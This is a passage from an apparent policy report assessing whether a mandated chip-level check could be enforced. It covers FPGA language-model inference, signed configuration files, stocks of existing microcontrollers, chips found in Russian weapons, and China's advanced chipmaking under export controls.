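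*Pipeline-Stage-Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations of a RISC-V Processor* (Darvishi, 2025) compares the same 32-bit processor on a 20 nm FPGA and in a 7 nm custom layout. Design software predicted an average of 493 MHz for the FPGA and 1.85 GHz for the custom version, which is about 3.8 times as fast. The custom version's newer process accounts for part of the difference. Signals on the slowest path spent an average of 68% of their time in the wiring in the FPGA, compared with 27% in the custom layout. The FPGA's share is higher mainly because a signal may have to pass through several programmable switches between two lookup tables.

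### Language models on FPGAs

Large FPGA cards can run language models at useful speeds. To write one word fragment, or token, for a single user, the hardware has to read most or all of the model from memory. The memory's speed therefore sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / data read per token

In *Cruella*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on an AMD Alveo U55C FPGA card. The card reads 6.73 GB from memory for each token, and its memory can deliver 460 GB per second, so the limit is about 68 tokens per second. It reached 36.8 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The card also ran GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model.

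Other researchers have reduced the amount of arithmetic. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on an AMD V80 card, replacing much of the multiplication with lookups of precomputed results. Lookups suit an FPGA because it has a lot of memory spread among its circuits. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 33.1% to 30.8%. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports a faster FPGA system for a model with its own architecture.

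| Work | Model | Tokens per second on the FPGA | FPGA power | GPU on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 36.8 | 67 W | A40, about 77 tokens per second |
| He and colleagues | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | published only as a ratio | 190 W peak for the card | A100, slower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 |
| *SymbolicLight V2* | its own architecture | 643 | about 28 W | RTX 5090, 407 tokens per second at about 164 W |

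The last result overstates how well FPGAs compare with GPUs, because the FPGA used integer arithmetic while the GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take more memory and energy. The model was also probably small. The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 TB per second, so at 407 tokens per second it reads at most 4.4 GB per token, or 1.1 billion 32-bit numbers. The model can't have many more parameters than that unless it leaves many of them unused for each token.

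He and colleagues also chose a small model, which does not use a GPU's memory efficiently. They estimate that on a 32-billion-parameter model, their method would run at 0.8 times the speed of an A100 running a four-bit version of the model. They report that well-optimised GPUs run language models two to six times faster than earlier FPGA designs. The A100 and A40 both date from 2020, so a current GPU would widen the gap.

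FPGAs compare better on energy. In short conversations, the A40 averaged 2.7 times the speed of Yang and colleagues' card across several models but used 1.75 times as much energy per token. The FPGA's energy advantage mostly disappeared in long conversations. FPGAs can also assist GPUs with steps that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that such pairs cut energy use by a factor of 1.07 to 4.66. But pairing does not help someone avoid the check if the GPU already contains it.

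All three systems in the table were serving one user at a time, which hides how little arithmetic an FPGA can do. With many users, a GPU reads the model once and calculates a token for each of them. Training also needs far more arithmetic for each read. In the 16-bit formats common in training, He and colleagues list a peak of 5.3 trillion operations per second for the V80 at the clock speed of their design, and 312 trillion for the A100. Matching a single A100 would take

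312 / 5.3 ≈ 59 cards, with a combined peak power of 59 × 190 W ≈ 11 kW.

The A100 draws at most 300 W. Training a frontier model on FPGAs would therefore be extremely wasteful, even before counting the cost of connecting the cards.

Large FPGA cards are also expensive. *SpeedLLM* (2025) prices an Alveo U280 at about $8,000 and an A100 GPU at $17,000. A second-hand gaming card costs a few hundred dollars and can run an 8-billion-parameter model about as fast as Yang and colleagues' FPGA. As long as such cards are available, few people would buy an FPGA just to run a language model without the check.

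### Could the makers enforce a check?

A few companies design most FPGAs. AMD, which bought Xilinx in 2022, and Altera design most of the large ones, while Lattice and Microchip specialise in smaller ones. These companies rely heavily on the same foundries as other chip designers. TSMC, for example, manufactured the FPGA that Kuon and Rose measured. A government with influence over these foundries could therefore also impose rules on FPGAs.

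Governments already restrict exports of the largest FPGAs. American rules cover those with more than 700 digital inputs and outputs, or with very fast serial connections. The chip in Precursor has at most 250 inputs and outputs, well below the first limit. The rules also restrict only who may buy a chip, so a lawful buyer can load any circuit onto it.

Makers could go further and require signed configuration files. They would permanently store a verification key in each FPGA, and the chip would load only files with a matching signature. The maker or a regulator would sign a file only after confirming that any processor in it contains the check.

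Much of the technology for mandatory signing already exists. Precursor's configuration file is encrypted, and the FPGA decrypts it at startup, according to a talk transcript on diyhpl.us. The processor then verifies a signature on the next piece of software before running it. Precursor's owner controls the keys, but under mandatory signing the maker or regulator would control them, so people who wanted to avoid trusting a chip company would have to trust whoever signs the files.

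Signing would also create a lot of work, because engineers compile a design repeatedly while they test it and each version would need its own signature. Even an unchanged design can produce many different files. Darvishi compiled one processor 30 times with different starting points for the layout software, and its maximum speed varied from 472 to 510 MHz. A signing service would have to handle all these files automatically.

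An automatic service could reconstruct the circuit from the file, but proving that the check controls a processor would be as hard for the service as for a foundry reviewing a layout. The service would also have to recognise AI hardware that looks nothing like an ordinary processor, such as the multiplier arrays that Yang and colleagues use. Some circuits become general-purpose computers only after the owner loads instructions as data, so the service might have to reject or restrict those too.

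Mandatory signing seems most practical for large data-centre FPGAs, which have fewer buyers and cost enough to justify the extra work. Lawmakers could exempt small FPGAs. The requirement would make it harder to run large language models on new FPGAs without a signature check, but the exemption would leave out controllers that use small FPGAs.

The protection could also fail. In 2020, German researchers found a way around the encryption of Xilinx's 7-Series, the family that includes Precursor's chip. The flaw is in the silicon, so Xilinx could not fix it with an update. A similar flaw in FPGAs designed to accept only signed files could let a whole generation of them load unsigned ones.

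### Old chips, open tools and Chinese makers

A signing rule would do little about FPGAs that people already own. The circuit that loads the configuration file is built permanently into the chip, so the maker generally cannot add a signature requirement after the sale. Telecommunications companies have used FPGAs for decades, and chip designers use them to test processors before manufacture. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft ran neural networks on FPGAs for its Bing search engine and Azure cloud service. Some of this equipment will probably reach the second-hand market, although ordinary microcontrollers are a much larger source of unregulated controllers.

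Makers could put the check in their design software instead, since most keep the format of their configuration files secret. But volunteers have worked out several formats. They make a small change to a design, compile it with the official software and see which bits of the file differ. After many comparisons, they know which bit controls which table or switch and can write their own software.

These open tools now cover the whole route from a circuit description to a finished file. GeekcampSG's *Verifiable Computing Project*, a set of talk slides, lists Yosys for translating the design, nextpnr for placing and connecting it, and F4PGA for generating the file. F4PGA supports Xilinx's 7-Series and Lattice's iCE40 and ECP5 families. Precursor uses a 7-Series chip, along with an iCE40 chip to manage its power. Users could therefore easily avoid a check in the official software on many small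 FPGAs.

Users of the large chips depend more on official software. He and colleagues used AMD's Vitis and Vivado programs for their language-model system, and the open tools on GeekcampSG's list do not support the V80. If AMD added a check to future versions of its software, people with older copies could probably keep using them for the chips those copies support, but they would have trouble using newer chips.

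China has its own FPGA makers, including Gowin, Anlogic and Pango. Hobbyists can buy boards with small Gowin chips for less than $20, and open tools support some of these chips. If China rejected a signing rule, its companies could keep selling FPGAs that accept any file. Their FPGAs are generally smaller than AMD's largest ones, so they would be more useful as controllers than as hardware for large language models.

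## Microcontrollers already in circulation: stock, stockpiles and salvage

Manufacturers have already sold hundreds of billions of microcontrollers, each a complete small computer on one chip. None of them contains the mandated check, and a new law would not add it. Someone who wants a controller without the check therefore does not need a fab, a shuttle slot or an FPGA.

### Thirty billion a year

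The market-research firm IC Insights put microcontroller shipments in 2021 at a record 30.9 billion, according to Design & Reuse's *Microcontrollers Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound*. It expected shipments to grow by 3% a year, to 35.8 billion in 2026. Its forecasts can be far off, though. In 2018 it predicted shipments of 43.8 billion for 2022, according to I-Connect007's *MCUs Sales to Reach Record-High Annual Revenues Through 2022*.

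Even so, 30 billion a year is a fair average for the past decade. IC Insights expected shipments of 25.4 billion in 2015, according to Design & Reuse's *Microcontroller Unit Shipments Surge but Falling Prices Sap Sales Growth*. If shipments grew steadily between the known figures, and by 3% a year after 2021, manufacturers shipped about 298 billion microcontrollers from 2016 to 2025.

TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast an average microcontroller price of $1.01 for 2025, five cents less than in 2024.

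One of these chips is enough to fly a drone. The Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone with a range of 120 km, uses an STM32F103VC from the Swiss-based company STMicroelectronics in its flight control system. The chip runs at 72 MHz and has 48 KB of working memory. A flight controller reads the drone's motion sensors many times a second, compares its position in the air with the intended one and corrects the difference. Running a pump or a valve is easier, because the chip only has to read a sensor and switch a larger transistor that supplies the power. An 8-billion-parameter language model, however, needs more than 80,000 times the chip's memory.

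### In use, unsold or scrapped

Most existing microcontrollers are in devices that people still use. If these devices last about ten years, they contain roughly 300 billion microcontrollers. About 40% of those shipped in 2018 were for smartcards, such as bank cards, and these are hard to reuse because they have few connections and their makers design them to resist tampering. Excluding smartcards leaves about 180 billion. Few of these are for sale as separate chips, but an owner can sometimes reprogram a whole device. A washing machine's control board, for example, already has the circuits for driving a motor.

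Unsold microcontrollers are much easier to use because they are new, blank and identical, and come with full documentation. If manufacturers and distributors together hold three months of shipments, they have nearly 8 billion. Companies own this stock and keep records of it, so a government could require them to declare it.

Scrap is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody keeps a list of the chips in it. It includes discarded appliances, old cars and boxes of forgotten circuit boards, along with some FPGAs. Most of these chips will never be worth removing.

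### Commercial chips in Russian weapons

Russia's war against Ukraine is the best-documented case of a buyer obtaining ordinary chips despite a determined effort to stop it. In *Silicon Lifeline*, Byrne, Somerville and colleagues (2022) examined 27 Russian military systems for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think-tank. They found at least 450 different foreign components, at least 318 of them from American companies. Microcontrollers and microprocessors were among the most common types.

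Byrne and colleagues found that only 81 of the components they examined were on the American control list for goods with both civilian and military uses. Many of the others were ordinary parts that online distributors sell in many countries. Military-grade electronics withstand heat, shock and vibration better, but a weapons maker can sometimes use civilian parts and accept more failures, according to RUSI's *Can the Private Sector Help Cut Russia's Silicon Lifeline?*.

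Ukraine's government keeps a public database of foreign components found in weapons. The database had more than 2,000 entries when the National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) launched it in December 2023, and by 30 September 2026 it had 6,107 components from 208 weapon units, according to War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*. One missile, the RM-48U, contained a Texas Instruments microcontroller from a family that engineers commonly use for motors and power supplies. The database's growth mainly reflects how many weapons investigators have taken apart, so it doesn't measure how many chips Russia uses.

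Another Ukrainian figure is almost certainly too low. In July 2026, the presidential sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said that the weapons Russia had fired at Kyiv and its region in six months contained 35,000 foreign components, according to President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). He counted 5,700 drones and 662 missiles, so the average would be between five and six components per weapon. But investigators found 96 in a single Geran-4 drone that August, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Presidential commissioner*. If that drone was typical, the drones alone contained

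5,700 × 96 ≈ 547,000 foreign components.

Some of the drones may have been simpler decoys, which would lower the total. Even a million components a year would equal about one for every 30,000 microcontrollers made worldwide, and many of the components are not microcontrollers. A flow this small is hard to block by limiting the overall supply.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons parts, works closely with Ukraine's authorities but has reached similar conclusions independently. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) reports that CAR has documented well over 12,000 components in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. In one North Korean missile, CAR identified more than 290 components, all foreign. It has found no evidence that North Korea makes its own chips for these weapons, so a state can apparently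 build guided missiles without a chip industry.

### Did the chips come from dishwashers?

In May 2022, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo told senators that Russian forces were fixing military equipment with parts from dishwashers and refrigerators (Taylor, 2022, *Russian troops are resorting to dishwasher and refrigerator parts*). She later added breast pumps to the list (Euromaidan Press, *US Commerce Secretary*). Politicians and journalists often repeated the claim as evidence that sanctions were working.

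Hayes reports that nobody has found direct evidence that the chips in Russian missiles were salvaged from household appliances. Many of the foreign components in Russian weapons are of the same types as those in household goods such as microwaves, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022). Finding a type of chip used in washing machines in a missile is therefore not evidence that it was taken from one.

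The production dates also suggest that most of the chips were new. A Shahed drone that Ukraine recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a power converter made between 9 and 15 January that year. If the converter was salvaged, it must have been built into an appliance, sold and removed again within about three months. Some soldiers may have repaired equipment with salvaged parts, but large-scale salvage is a poor explanation for the parts that investigators have traced.

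CAR traced hundreds of supply chains, for parts from different manufacturers, back to a handful of large distributors. Most of the middlemen had no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities and were trading for profit. A European manufacturer whose signal relay CAR found in a North Korean missile said that companies mass-produce such parts without serial numbers and cannot effectively track later sales. Brand owners have confirmed to CAR that some of the parts are counterfeit.

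### The supply in 2026

*US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Russia was still getting new foreign parts in the summer of 2026, despite nearly 24,000 sanctions on people and organisations linked to it. The Geran-4 from August contained seven components made that year. Russian missile makers buy through intermediaries in other countries, and new intermediaries appear almost as quickly as governments sanction the old ones.

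Sanctions sometimes cut off the supply of a particular part. The President of Ukraine reports that one Dutch company's components disappeared from Shahed drones after Ukraine worked with manufacturers and police abroad.

Russia has had mixed success in replacing foreign chips. CAR examined a Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024 in which 29% of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023. Part of this jump may be because Russian parts reach the factory sooner than foreign parts, which pass through intermediaries. Many of the Russian parts were fairly simple, such as voltage regulators and single transistors.

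Processors seem harder to replace. Vlasiuk told Interfax-Ukraine that Russia had replaced the Texas Instruments processors in Kinzhal missiles with its own chips in 2023, but that a missile shot down in May 2026 had American processors again. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia keeps using American components in ballistic, cruise missiles*, he dates a similar attempt to 2025. He concludes that the Russian chips did not work well enough. That is plausible, but Russia may also have been unable to make enough of them, and Vlasiuk has an interest in showing that stricter sanctions would hurt Russia.

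The Russian case is a limited guide to the effects of a mandated check, because Russia depends mostly on chips that factories are still making. If every new chip contained the check, buyers would have to rely on old stock, which is harder than buying chips still in production. There is some evidence that old parts can remain usable for a long time. CAR traced a European component made in 2017 to a North Korean missile recovered in 2024. Vlasiuk also described a Russian board with a Texas Instruments processor marked 1986 and AMD chips from 1996. However, manufacturers often print a design's copyright year on the package, so those chips could be newer than they look.

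### A lawful stockpile

Rochester Electronics, an American company, stocks and manufactures chips that their original makers have discontinued. Its customers include companies that need spare parts for aircraft, factory machinery and other equipment that stays in service for decades. Redesigning and recertifying such equipment around a new chip can cost far more than buying the discontinued one.

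Rochester claims to stock more than 15 billion devices under over 200,000 part numbers, in a company description that the chipmaker Qorvo reproduces. Altium's *Rochester Electronics now on Octopart* (2017) gave a figure of more than 5 billion. The total covers semiconductors of every kind, and Rochester does not give a separate number for microcontrollers. If 1% of the 15 billion were microcontrollers, Rochester would have more than 150 million of them.

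The company also has more than 12 billion bare dies, which it can package to order. It has manufactured over 20,000 types of device and says it could make more than 70,000. According to the trade publication Evertiq, the original manufacturers transfer their design information directly to the company, so it does not have to work out the old designs.

A law would therefore have to define what counts as a new chip. If the law went by the date the wafer was made, Rochester could go on packaging its 12 billion dies without the check. If it went by the date of packaging or sale, hospitals and airlines might be unable to get spare parts. When fresh wafers are made from an old design, adding the check would change the chip, which might then no longer work as an exact replacement. Lawmakers would probably exempt spare parts, and they would then have to stop other buyers from using the exemption.

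This kind of stockpile is at least easy to supervise, because one company holds it, knows what each part is and depends on agreements with more than 70 manufacturers. A government could require customers to show which machine a part is for before they can buy it.

### What limits salvage

Salvaging microcontrollers from old devices is harder than buying new ones, partly because each salvaged chip already contains a program (firmware). Manufacturers often lock the firmware so that competitors cannot copy it. On many chips, a user can erase the firmware and the lock together and load a new program. Other chips have a permanent lock, or a program built into the silicon, and can only run their original program.

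A salvaged chip also has an unknown history. Static electricity, moisture or the heat used to remove it may have caused damage that shows up only later. The buyer has to identify the model, find its documentation and test its memory, inputs and outputs. Rochester's customers avoid this work because their parts come directly from the manufacturer or its licensed successor.

Salvaging a microcontroller costs more in labour than buying a new one. If removing, cleaning, erasing and testing each chip takes 15 minutes, a worker paid $20 an hour adds $5 to a part that sells for about $1 new. One full-time worker could process about 8,000 a year. Large-scale salvage therefore makes little economic sense today, but could become profitable if a rule made unchecked chips scarce and expensive.

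Ageing is a smaller problem than it may seem, because a microcontroller can outlast the program stored on it. Manufacturers typically guarantee that a stored program will last ten to twenty years, and rewriting it starts that period again. Corroded contacts and worn-out components elsewhere on the board often fail before the chip does.

Finally, salvage suits an individual much better than a manufacturer, because the builder has to design around whichever chips are available. Microcontrollers differ in voltage, pin layout, memory and programming tools. For one pump controller, this may mean a weekend of extra work. Someone who wants to build 10,000 of the same device needs a large supply of one model, perhaps from a popular appliance, or has to maintain dozens of versions of the design.

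### Drawing down the stock

Suppose that a rule takes effect after ten years of shipments at 30 billion a year, and that people can eventually recover one chip in a thousand:

10 × 30 billion × 0.001 = 300 million chips.

The recovery rate is only an assumption. To see how long the stock would last, suppose also that a fraction r of it is lost each year to decay and disposal, and that people use up u chips a year. A stock that starts with N chips then runs out after

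T = (1/r) × ln(1 + r × N / u) years.

With losses of 10% a year, the results are as follows.

| Chips used per year | One in a thousand recoverable (300 million) | One in a million recoverable (300,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 years | 14 years |
| 1 million | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10 million | 14 years | 11 days |

By the estimate above, Russia would use up about a million foreign components of all kinds a year on the drones it fires at Kyiv and its region. Leaving out smartcards reduces the initial stock to 180 million, which would still last 29 years at that rate, compared with 34 years if smartcards are included.

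The answer depends heavily on the recovery rate. If only one chip in a million were recovered, old chips could not support mass production for long, though they would still be plentiful for hobbyists and small groups. The calculation leaves out unsold inventory, which could easily be larger than everything recovered from scrap.

### How slowly a rule would work

A rule on new microcontrollers would first affect manufacturers, who need large numbers of identical chips. They would soon have to use chips with the check, so ordinary new appliances would contain it. Older devices would disappear gradually. If they last ten years on average and break down at random, 61% of those in use when the rule began would still be running after five years, 37% after ten and 14% after twenty. Many discarded devices would still contain usable chips.

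People could also stockpile chips before the rule took effect. At the average price, a million microcontrollers cost about $1 million, and they would fit in a van. If lawmakers announced the rule a year in advance, manufacturers would ship about 30 billion more unchecked chips in the meantime. Governments could limit hoarding by making distributors declare their stocks and report unusually large orders. CAR found that many supply chains run through a few distributors, which suggests that overseeing distributors would achieve the most.

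For at least a few decades, then, a rule could make unchecked microcontrollers more expensive and harder to get in bulk, but it could not stop a determined person from getting one. A DNA synthesiser that relies on the check would therefore need other parts, such as its pumps or chemical cartridges, that work only with the original controller. This would stop someone from swapping the chip, but not from building a comparable machine out of ordinary pumps and valves.

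## China's advanced chips under export controls

A state that rejects the mandated check may have to make its own AI processors for its data centres. China is the largest test of how far a state can get without the best chipmaking tools. The United States and its allies restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines for military and economic reasons, but a state that refused the check could face similar restrictions. Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, designs China's best-known advanced chips, and SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), the country's largest foundry, manufactures them.

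### The controls

- **2018:** The United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. ASML has never sold one to a Chinese customer, it told Reuters for *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).
- **2019:** Washington put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American companies from dealing with it without a licence.
- **2022:** Washington extended the restrictions to China's whole chip industry, according to Kwang and Lee in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*. The Netherlands has since restricted some of the better DUV machines too.
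- **December 2024:** Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

### From the 2023 phone to the Kirin 9030

Huawei's Kirin chips disappeared from new phones after the controls cut off its suppliers, and returned in August 2023, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. SMIC made the 2023 chip without EUV machines, using a 7 nm-class process called N+2. The chip surprised many people in Washington, although TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018.

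In December 2025, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip with an improved process called N+3. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025) places N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits 224 million into the same area.

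Wire spacing alone can make SMIC's N+3 process look better than it is. Its closest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in an Intel chip made with 18A, Intel's newest process, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*. Yet N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A, because density also depends on transistor size and how tightly designers can arrange the transistors. Another teardown found a large gap in energy efficiency, according to Lee (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*.

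### Printing one layer several times

An immersion DUV scanner's limit of about 36 nm applies to the gaps as well as the lines, so a pattern printed in one exposure repeats every 72 nm at best. SMIC gets to 32.5 nm by multiple patterning, which builds one layer's pattern in several rounds. One method divides the lines between two masks:

1. The fab assigns every second line to each mask, so that neighbouring lines on a mask are twice as far apart.
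2. It prints the first mask and etches the lines into a hard film on the wafer.
3. It coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the second mask's lines in the gaps and etches them into the same film.
4. It uses the finished film as a stencil to etch the complete pattern into the layer below.

The scanner has to place the second set of lines midway between the first. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 16 nm wide. If the second set lands 3 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 19 and 13 nm. Wires on either side of a narrow gap may touch or interfere with each other's signals. As a rule of thumb, the error should be at most a tenth of the feature size, or 1.6 nm in this case.

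A second method avoids much of this problem by letting a film set the distance between the lines:

1. The fab prints widely spaced temporary lines.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over their tops and sides and over the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides.
4. It removes the temporary lines, which leaves two thin walls for each of them.

The walls are twice as close together as the original lines. If the fab treats them as new temporary lines and repeats the process, it gets four walls for each printed line. One round can reduce the scanner's 72 nm spacing to 36 nm, and two rounds can reduce it to 18 nm. SMIC's wires, with a spacing of 32.5 nm, are therefore slightly too close together for a single round.

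The second method makes only parallel lines, which join in loops around the ends of the temporary lines. To make a circuit from the parallel lines, the fab has to cut them in the right places with additional masks. Each additional mask must line up with the pattern underneath, so overlay errors remain a problem.

Each round also takes time on the scanner and adds coating, etching and cleaning steps. A layer that needs four exposures takes up as much scanner time as four simple layers. The extra steps add defects as well. Suppose a fab needs 30 more rounds than it would with EUV, and each leaves 0.01 fatal defects per square centimetre. The total is 0.3, which multiplies the yield of a 1.37 cm² phone chip by

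exp(−0.3 × 1.37) ≈ 0.66

and that of an 8 cm² AI processor by

exp(−0.3 × 8) ≈ 0.09.

SMIC can probably shrink its circuits further with DUV, but each additional round of patterning makes production slower, costlier and riskier. In 2025, TrendForce cited a Taiwanese newspaper's judgement that SMIC would find it hard to match American AI chips on cost because it relies on multiple patterning.

### How many of the chips work?

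SMIC does not publish its yields, and outsiders' figures are mostly assumptions. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues call the yields of its 7 nm-class processes poor, especially for large AI chips. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of size with a phone chip of 137 mm² and an assumed yield of 70%. By the formula in the first section, this implies

−ln(0.70) / 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 fatal defects per cm².

The same defect density gives very different yields for the dies in Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Each processor combines two dies.

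| Die | Area | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| A die near the largest printable size | 800 mm² | 12% |

This is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. The change would double the yield but leave less silicon in each processor.

In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights predicted that SMIC's N+3 process would not be viable for data-centre chips because large dies would have low yields. But Huawei was already mass-producing one version of the Ascend 950 that quarter, and Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes the chip's dies with N+3. TechInsights may still be right that low yields make such chips expensive, but a government that wants them badly enough can pay for the failed ones. TechInsights also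 suggests in *The $100 Billion Question* that smaller dies and advanced packaging could raise yields to a reasonable level.

### AI chip output and the shortage of memory

Estimates of Huawei's past output agree closely. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues give 507,000 Ascend processors for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, and Epoch AI gives 800,000 for 2025. Forecasts for 2026 differ by a factor of five or six.

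| Source | Ascend processors in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| Notebookcheck, a technology news site | about 1 million of the 910C | HBM, with supplies limited |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Chinese and foreign HBM, and slower memory |

Most of the difference comes from assumptions about memory. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to be enough for only 240,000 processors, which is close to the lowest forecast. It adds 430,000 with HBM that Huawei stockpiled earlier or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 with HBM smuggled in during 2026. The remaining 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in large quantities. Huawei sells these mainly for the first stage of answering a request, when a model processes the user's text and needs less memory bandwidth.

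The 1.5 million processors have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of that. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, which probably widens the gap in practice.

China had time to build a large stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, it bought 13 million HBM stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the 2024 rule's announcement and its enforcement. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's main memory maker, plans to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would probably stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

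The supply of processor dies is less of a constraint for Huawei. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. A wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies. At the 18% yield from the example, a year's production would be enough for

45,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.18 / 2 ≈ 3.9 million processors.

SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve Huawei's rivals. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the limited capacity as a more immediate problem for the Chinese industry than chip design. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe industry-wide shortage in 2027, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

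Scarcity has already pushed up prices. Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of these chips for one data centre, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Stacking transistors instead of shrinking them

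In 2026, Huawei announced that it would match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It plans to stack and bond two or more layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area without making them smaller. Signals could also take short vertical connections instead of long wires across the chip.

Huawei used the technique in the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip it launched in autumn 2026. Huawei reports a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in 2025, and plans to reach 400 million in 2031. Epoch AI gives only 113 million for the process behind the 2025 chip, so Huawei evidently counts more generously. By Huawei's count, two full layers at the 2025 density could hold at most 310 million, so the 2031 target requires a third layer or denser circuits.

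Stacking also lowers yield, because both dies have to work if the fab bonds them without testing them first. At the defect density in the example, about half of the stacks made from small phone dies would work, but fewer than 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Heat is also a bigger problem for AI processors, which produce hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 watts for a phone chip. Huawei does not plan to stack the circuits of its Ascend processors until 2030.

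TechInsights analyst Hutcheson thinks the plan is feasible, though the concept isn't new. He told LaPedus for *Foundryecosystem Report* that it "may deliver a good enough solution, but not best in class."

### Whose machines made the chips?

SMIC made its advanced chips without EUV lithography, but it had a lot of other foreign equipment. ASML's NXT:1980 scanners can print 7 nm-class chips. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues reported that ASML could still sell them in China, even to certain SMIC plants.

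Chinese companies also bought other machines before restrictions took effect. The United States often announced restrictions in advance, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar ones months later or not at all. Chinese buyers used these delays to order years' worth of equipment. SMIC and CXMT have received tools worth tens of billions of dollars and still depend on foreign chemicals and materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

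Foreign companies made many of China's AI chips. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought the wafers, worth about $500 million, through a company called Sophgo. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI processor of 2025, found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

This failure suggests that other rules binding foundries could also fail, although a mandated check would be easier to enforce in one respect, because TSMC would have to find the check in the chip's layout rather than know who was behind the order, as the export controls required.

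China is starting to replace some foreign chipmaking machines with its own. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has started producing immersion DUV scanners, according to Potkin in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The scanners still need testing and are far from matching those of the Dutch company ASML. Chinese chipmakers still buy heavily from ASML, and China accounted for about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026.

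SMEE, an older Chinese manufacturer, claims that its simpler dry scanners have helped produce more than 10 million wafers. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* cites a Bernstein Research estimate that Chinese companies may supply 28% of the country's wafer-processing equipment in 2026 and 52% in 2028. The chips China made from 2023 to 2026 are good evidence that a state can make 7 nm-class processors without EUV, but poor evidence of whether it could do so if it had to build every machine itself.

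### China's own EUV machine

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had finished a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from old ASML machines. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, many times the space of ASML's bus-sized machines. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

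The optics are the main difficulty. Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so the machine has to focus it with extremely precise mirrors. The researchers have struggled to get mirrors as good as the ones the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

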